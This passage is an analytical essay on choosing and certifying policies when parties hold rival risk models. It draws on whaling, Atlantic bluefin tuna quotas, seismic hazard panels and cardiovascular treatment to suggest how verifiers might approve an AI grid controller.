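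In *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, Bahel and Sprumont (2020) consider people who can lie about both their values and their beliefs. A group must choose a plan that specifies an outcome for every state of the world. There are at least three outcomes, everyone maximises expected utility, and the group must adopt any plan that is everyone's favourite. If all outcomes are available in every state and honesty is always each person's best strategy, the group has to choose some person's favourite outcome in each state.

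This allows more than dictatorship, because different people can decide in different states, and their beliefs can affect who decides where, but it rules out compromise. An earlier version of the paper, *Strategyproof Choice of Acts* (Bahel and Sprumont, 2017), gives an example with two people and three outcomes. The first outcome is worth 0.99 to each person. The second is worth 1 to one person and 0 to the other, and the third is worth the reverse. No honest rule of this kind can choose the first outcome.

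The rules that survive can also be unsafe. One of them would let each of the two regions awaiting a storm choose the controller's settings for the case where the storm hits its own side. If each region thought the other's case more likely, they would swap cases. Each is 99.9% sure that the storm will hit the other side, so they would swap, and the region that was hit would get the settings its neighbour prefers.

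*Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts* (Panda and Pramanik, 2026) shows that only dictatorship remains if honesty must also be obviously best, meaning that the worst result of telling the truth is at least as good as the best result of lying.

These theorems show that opportunities to manipulate are hard to eliminate, but parties may not always take them. Dietrich and List point out that a manipulator needs to know what the others will report, work out which lie would help, and be willing to tell it. A verifier can make all three harder.

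### Deterring false reports

If the parties publish their models, lies become harder to sustain. To give R a false score of 15, B has to change an assumption in its model, such as how often cables fail in frost, and this will usually change its predictions for other policies and past winters too. The parties could also submit sealed models before anyone proposes a policy and then open them all together, so that B would not know what the others had predicted or which policy it would want to block. Publishing models works less well against a false claim about a danger that only R could cause, because no past record would contradict it.

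Scoring the parties' predictions against what happens is much weaker when harm is rare. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to do best by stating her true probability. One such rule fines her in proportion to the square of the difference between her stated probability and the outcome, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. If B believes 3 in 10,000 and claims 15, its expected fine rises by

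(0.0015 − 0.0003)² = 0.00000144

of the maximum. With a maximum fine of £10m a year, the lie costs B about £14 a year. Other scoring rules punish it more, but if B succeeds in blocking R, R never runs and nobody can score the prediction. Scoring is more useful for claims that the parties can test often, such as whether backup generators start in the cold.

An independent auditor can trace B's assumption about cables to its source before any blackout happens, and check whether B relies on it elsewhere. If B's maintenance budget assumes that the cables are sound, she has a reason to doubt the alarming figure. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) supports looking for such mismatches. In its model, a platform merges opinions from several networks, and inconsistencies between a person's reports on different networks reveal that person's leverage. But auditors also lack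 data on rare disasters, and an auditor who can reject models has much of the power of a consensus modeller, so the parties would have good reason to fight over who appoints her.

Putting the burden of proof on objectors would stop some frivolous vetoes, but demanding statistical proof would also silence correct warnings about rare harms. Even if C is right about Q, it cannot produce a record of blackouts under a policy that nobody has tried. It would be more reasonable to ask C to describe a specific chain of events leading to a blackout, in enough detail for others to test the parts. Supporters of manual operation should have to defend their predictions in the same way, since keeping the human operators also has risks.

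Compensation can satisfy a party with a sincere objection, but it also rewards exaggeration. Suppose Q saves the region an extra £40m, and a year with harm costs C £1bn. C expects 31 more such years per 10,000 under Q than under P, which is an expected cost of £3.1m a year, so C should accept any payment above that. But if C claims to predict 400 years with harm per 10,000 under Q instead of 40, the same calculation justifies a payment of £39.1m.

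The parties could agree that A will pay C only after harm occurs. If A really predicts harm in 1 year out of 10,000, promising C £1bn for each such year costs A an expected £100,000 a year. If C is right, the expected cost is £4m a year, so A has a reason not to understate the risk. If the harm is rare, however, a company might go bankrupt long before it has to pay, and money cannot compensate people who have died.

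Neither kind of payment makes Q safer. If C accepts money and lowers its stated prediction to 10, the verifier will issue a certificate for a model that C does not believe. The region will then lose its guarantee, which was that Q meets the threshold as long as at least one party is right. The verifier should keep C's prediction of 40 on record and report separately that C has consented to the risk.

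### Parties that cannot build a model

A small town or a patients' group may be unable to produce a world model. It would then have no prediction to contribute to a mixture and no way to object under the every-model test, so the people most exposed to a blackout could have the least influence over the test.

The easiest remedy is a shared base model whose assumptions each party can change. A town could accept the engineers' description of the grid and replace only their figures for frost. Without doing any mathematics, residents can also contribute facts such as which clinic has no generator or which road floods before repair crews can use it. However, every model built on the same base will share its mistakes, so adding more such models gives less protection than it seems to.

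A public fund could pay for separate models. A levy of 1% on R's savings would raise £400,000 a year. The town should choose its own modeller, because a modeller chosen by the grid operator would have a reason to please the operator. The fund should also pay the same fee whether or not the model supports the policy.

Groups with similar concerns could share a modeller or adopt a model that another party has published. Under the every-model test, a duplicate model never changes the verdict, so nobody gains by registering extra groups to submit copies. Copies would increase a model's influence under a mixture that gives each group equal weight.

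The every-model test is more vulnerable to a new group that brings an alarming model. A company could fund such a group to keep a competitor's controller off the grid. To limit this, the region could require each group to show that the people it represents are exposed to the harm, and to disclose who pays for its model.

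## Fisheries, earthquake hazard and medicine: approving policies with rival models

Fisheries regulators often have to approve rules for turning survey data into catch limits while their scientists disagree about the consequences. The scientists first simulate each rule in several rival models of the same fish or whale population. According to the fisheries scientist Butterworth, this approach began at the International Whaling Commission and spread slowly to other species.

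### Whaling

Scientists often disagree about the boundaries between whale stocks, which are separate breeding populations. The International Whaling Commission considered two hypotheses about Bryde's whales in the western North Pacific. In the first, one stock lives in area 1 and the other in area 2. In the second, the two stocks mix in the eastern part of area 1. If they mix, whalers hunting there take animals from both, and a catch limit that looks safe under the first hypothesis may deplete one of them. The commission's scientists ran simulation trials under both hypotheses to decide which versions of the catch rule were acceptable.

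According to Pastene and Hatanaka of Tokyo's Institute of Cetacean Research, the scientists rank the plausibility of each hypothesis as high, medium or low. They do not have to agree on which one is right. The ranks largely determine whether a trial is labelled "high", "medium" or "no agreement", and the advice on catches depends on how well the whales fare in the trials at each level. This is closer to a plausible set than to a mixture, except that people rank the models and no formula updates the ranks. In the grid example, whether Q was approved would depend on the rank the scientists gave C's model.

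Grading can take years. The first full round for minke whales in the western North Pacific began in 1993 and ended in 2003.

Agreeing on a test did not settle whether to hunt whales. In *Resolution 1994-5* (1994), the International Whaling Commission's member countries accepted the procedure as the main scientific part of a future scheme for commercial whaling. But the Commission still describes the procedure as a source of advice on safe catch limits in case it ever reinstates commercial whaling. A country that objects to killing whales at all would have no reason to change its mind just because a rule passed the trials.

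### Bluefin tuna

In November 2022, the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted its first rule of this kind for Atlantic bluefin. NOAA Fisheries, a US agency, called the decision a landmark. ICCAT (2022) acknowledged that member governments had often struggled to set a quota before then, and that poor data had made it hard for scientists to give them reliable advice.

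The scientists still disagree about the western stock. One hypothesis is that it became less productive in the mid-1970s, so rebuilding it would not bring back the large numbers of young fish it used to produce. The other is that its productivity never changed, and a larger stock would produce more young. ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2022), a guide for the governments making the decision, gives each hypothesis a weight of 40%. The other 20% goes to a scenario in which productivity fell but recovers after ten years. The scientists combined these three options with two for the ages at which fish breed and die, four for the size of the population, and two for how far to trust data on the fish's length. That gives 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 models.

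They ran each rule 48 times in each model, over 30 simulated years, and weighted the results. Each run stayed in one model from start to finish, so this was a mixture test without the errors of step-by-step averaging. ICCAT set two main conditions, which a rule had to meet for the western and eastern stocks separately:

- After 30 years, there is at least a 60% chance that the stock is large enough and that boats are not overfishing it.
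- There is at most a 15% chance that the spawning stock falls below a danger level at any time in years 11 to 30.

The danger level is 40% of the spawning stock that would support the largest sustainable catch. Four rules reached the final round. The next table compares them when quotas change every three years. The "low point" is the lowest level that the spawning stock reaches in years 11 to 30, at the 15th percentile of the weighted runs. It must be at least 0.40, the danger level.

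| Rule | Developer | Low point, west | Low point, east | Yearly catch, west | Yearly catch, east | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR | Butterworth and Rademeyer | 0.40 | 0.41 | 2,460 t | 41,280 t | pass |
| FO | Canada | 0.42 | 0.41 | 2,510 t | 37,750 t | pass |
| TC | Carruthers | 0.37 | 0.35 | 2,390 t | 36,010 t | fail |
| LW | United States | 0.47 | 0.39 | 2,220 t | 37,880 t | fail |

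*Catches are medians of the 30-year average. All four rules aim for a 60% chance of a healthy stock.*

ICCAT chose BR. The American rule protected the western stock best but narrowly failed in the east. Canada's rule passed. Compared with BR, it would have given western fleets about 50 tonnes a year more and eastern fleets about 3,500 tonnes a year less. All four rules would have passed if the governments had chosen two-year quotas, or a 70% chance of a healthy stock instead of 60%. The 70% target would have reduced catches by about a tenth.

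BR is a simple rule that combines ten measures of abundance, including aerial surveys, larval counts and fishing boats' catch rates, and sets quotas in proportion to a three-year average. If the average drops below a set level, the quota falls faster, so halving the average from that level would cut the quota to a quarter. The rule then softens the change and limits it to a 20% rise or a 35% fall every three years.

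### What the tuna test would tolerate

Because ICCAT used a mixture, a rule could pass while doing badly under one of the main hypotheses. Suppose a rule has no chance of leaving a healthy stock under one hypothesis, which has a weight of 40%, but is certain to leave a healthy stock under all the others. The weighted average is 60%, so the rule passes.

The safety condition is stricter. Its limit of ε/w_i allows at most a 0.15/0.4 = 37.5% chance of falling below the danger level under either main hypothesis, and a 75% chance if productivity changes back. It sets no limit for any single model. With the weights the scientists first agreed on, no model has a weight above 3%, so a rule could be certain to fail in five of them and still pass. These figures are the worst the test would allow, and BR may do much better.

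A test that required success in every model would have been much harder to pass. In five of the 48 models, the western stock starts close to the danger level, so ICCAT ignores the first ten years when it checks this condition. If those years counted, even a complete fishing ban might fail in some of those models.

Even reducing the permitted risk from 15% to 10% would have greatly reduced the western catch. When scientists adjusted the TC rule to aim for 10%, its average western catch over 30 years fell from 2,360 tonnes a year to 710, while its eastern catch fell only from 36,790 to 34,300. Five of the 48 models are about 10% of the total, so with equal weights those five could have accounted for all of the permitted risk.

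A consensus test would have required ICCAT to choose one account of the western stock's productivity, which its scientists were still debating when the governments chose a rule.

### How ICCAT settled the weights

According to ICCAT, the scientists set the weights by taking a poll and rounding the results to the nearest 5%. They considered a future change in productivity less likely than the two main hypotheses, but kept it so that every rule would have to work under such a change. They agreed the weights could be reconsidered later, but the 40/40/20 split was still in place when the governments made their choice.

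Giving the main hypotheses equal weight meant neither side had to concede. One weakness of a poll is that a scientist could misreport her opinion if she knows which hypothesis would bring her country a larger quota. The scientists also tested rules in 44 less likely scenarios outside the weighted set. In one, boats secretly caught 20% more than their quota.

The governments then negotiated the conditions, the length of the quota cycle and the choice of rule, holding four preparatory meetings in 2022. They could bargain over how much risk to accept for a larger catch without bargaining over how fish reproduce. Policy and science were not fully separate, because BR's western formula triples the weights of three abundance measures to avoid a steep drop in the western quota in the 2030s. But the scientists simulated the rule with those weights, so its results include any extra risk the weights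 cause.

Not everyone was satisfied with the 60% target. A draft paragraph among the ICCAT papers contained a request for scientists to test a 65% target for the east while keeping 60% for the west, but the adopted text does not include it.

The rule now sets the quotas unless something happens that the models did not cover. Scientists check for such "exceptional circumstances" every year, and by 2028 ICCAT must finish a full review, which may change the models, the rule or both.

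### Earthquakes and the fifth expert

In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, each estimated how often earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Both relied on panels of experts because large earthquakes are rare there. Each study produced hazard curves, which give the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given level.

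*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reported that the two studies' mean curves differed significantly at most eastern sites, while their medians were much closer. The difference caused alarm because nobody understood its cause at the time.

The US Department of Energy needed to know which curves to use for its own facilities. The two groups' software gave similar results from the same inputs, so the software did not cause the difference between their curves. The department's *Basis For Recommendations* (1992) explains that Livermore's results were extremely sensitive to the input of one person, the fifth of its experts on how shaking weakens with distance. Livermore considered the mean a poor way to compare sites because outliers affect it so much, just as C's prediction of 40 affects the average of the parties' figures for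 Q.

The fifth expert even affected the medians. At the typical nuclear site, Livermore's median probability that shaking would exceed a fifth of the force of gravity was 1.67 times EPRI's with the fifth expert and 1.06 times without, according to the Department of Energy's *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration* (1992).

The Department of Energy used a consensus test. Its *Editorial Comments* (1992) explain that it started from the medians, as the most stable estimate, and added an allowance for uncertainty based on the range of results in both studies.

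The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also used a median when it set a standard for new plants. For each of 29 existing sites, it calculated the annual probability of shaking stronger than the site was designed for. The median was 1 in 100,000, and new plants would have to be designed for shaking with that probability. The NRC was comparing new plants with existing ones, much as the region might compare an AI controller with its human operators.

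Requiring a policy to pass under every model could have ruled out nuclear power throughout the northeastern United States. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the highest level on the Mercalli scale, would strike the whole region.

But the medians' stability did not make them accurate. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, preliminary results from 2004 raised the yearly probability for the same 29 sites to about 6 or 7 in 100,000, mostly because of new ground motion models. That change is larger than the difference between the medians of the Livermore and EPRI studies, which was generally a factor of two, according to the Department of Energy (1992). It does not prove that the fifth expert was right, but it shows that two studies can agree fairly closely on a figure that later research raises several times over.

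### Weights that describe a scientific community

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI responded by setting up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), a group of seven led by Robert Budnitz. It concluded that differences between studies usually came more from how the studies collected and combined opinions than from the science.

In *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), its members proposed that experts agree on a distribution that represents the views of all informed scientists, including those outside the panel. This is an easier goal than agreeing on one model, or even on one set of probabilities, which they did not expect experts to do. In the grid example, A, B and C might never agree about Q, but they might agree on how many grid engineers share each party's view.

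This gives the weights in a mixture a factual meaning. On a panel of five, the expert who was certain of intensity XII would have a weight of one in five. But if the whole panel, including that expert, agrees that only one seismologist in a hundred would hold that view, a weight of one in a hundred represents the field better. Such a change can decide the verdict, as it did for Q when the parties cut C's weight to 0.1.

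However, the share of scientists who hold a view is not the probability that it is true. SSHAC defines an outlier as an expert whose view is far from the others' and who cannot support it with data or reasoning that the other experts find solid. The second condition protects a dissenter with good evidence only if the experts who disagree with her accept that evidence.

SSHAC's most demanding process is designed to give dissenters a fair hearing. A small team runs a series of workshops in which the experts must evaluate every model, not just defend their own. Listeners must be able to explain an argument back to the person who made it, even if they reject it. Each expert then gives a personal assessment and an estimate of what the wider community thinks.

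The team also tries to make equal weights reasonable by ensuring that all the experts have seen the same data and arguments. Budnitz and colleagues note that equal weights make sense only if the experts are equally well informed and credible, and are either independent of one another or equally interdependent. If these efforts fail, the team can depart from equal weights, and it has final responsibility for the process, which gives it considerable power over the result.

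The National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions* praised SSHAC's contribution but said that its report dealt mainly with gathering and combining opinions, and much less with calculating the hazard from them.

The process is still used, at four levels of increasing cost and complexity. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, US plants used studies at the second-highest level to update their hazard estimates. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they compared the results with the shaking each plant was designed for to see which plants needed a new risk evaluation. Plants that did badly in the comparison therefore got more scrutiny and were not automatically ordered to close.

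### Treating heart disease

In medicine, Lauren Steimle, David Kaufman and Brian Denton studied how to manage blood pressure and cholesterol when published models of cardiovascular risk conflict. Their method, the multi-model Markov decision process, gives each risk model a weight and searches for the single treatment policy with the best weighted performance. They used a weighted mixture of models to design a policy, whereas ICCAT used one to approve a policy.

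Step-by-step averaging overstates the danger here. It takes the average of the models' yearly risks and finds the best policy for the result. Suppose one model gives a patient a 1% risk of a heart attack each year, and another gives 9%. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one heart attack is about 18% in the first model and 85% in the second, for an average of 52%. A single model with a 5% yearly risk gives 64%. If the models start with equal weights and the patient has no heart attack for 20 years, the first model's weight rises to about 84%, but a doctor using the 5% model would still treat the patient as having a 5% yearly risk.

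### What carries over to AI policies

AI verifiers could reuse models as ICCAT did. Developing the models and adopting a rule took from 2014 to 2022, but once the models existed, scientists could test many versions of each rule in all of them. The parties to an AI controller could likewise agree on a set of models and conditions before anyone proposes a policy, then run each new version through the same tests. Without that preparation, the process would be too slow for systems that developers replace every few months. SSHAC alone deliberated for four years, according to the USGS's *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (2009).

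The parties could also copy ICCAT's division of labour, in which scientists weight the models and governments decide how much risk to accept. This works only if the parties trust the scientists more than they trust one another. ICCAT and the IWC already had scientific committees, and US nuclear plants had a regulator. A company and a town arguing over a new AI system may have no comparable body.

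A safety verifier would need more simulations than ICCAT uses, because it would tolerate much less risk. If a policy causes no harm in 48 runs of one model, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk in that model is below about 6%. Showing that the risk is below the grid's threshold of 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless runs in each model, or a mathematical proof.

Tuna scientists also get new evidence every year. If the western stock starts to shrink, several surveys should show it, and the rule can cut the quota before the stock collapses. A grid controller that acts once an hour would make more than 26,000 decisions in a three-year quota cycle, and the first clear evidence against its model might be a deadly blackout. Yearly checks for exceptional circumstances would be too slow, so the controller would need automatic monitoring and a backup that could take over immediately.

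Earthquake hazard is a better comparison for rare disasters. Engineers cannot wait thousands of years to find out which expert was right, but they can study smaller earthquakes and improve their models of how shaking travels. Grid engineers can similarly improve their models by testing generators and cables.

An AI policy could be harder to predict than a fishing rule or a reactor building. Anyone with the survey data can calculate BR's next quota by hand, and an earthquake does not depend on a building's design. A controller that has learned its policy from data may react to an unfamiliar situation in ways its developers did not expect, and people may change how they use electricity once it is running. The parties' models would have to cover both kinds of reaction, and decades of experience with fish and earthquakes offer little help in predicting them.
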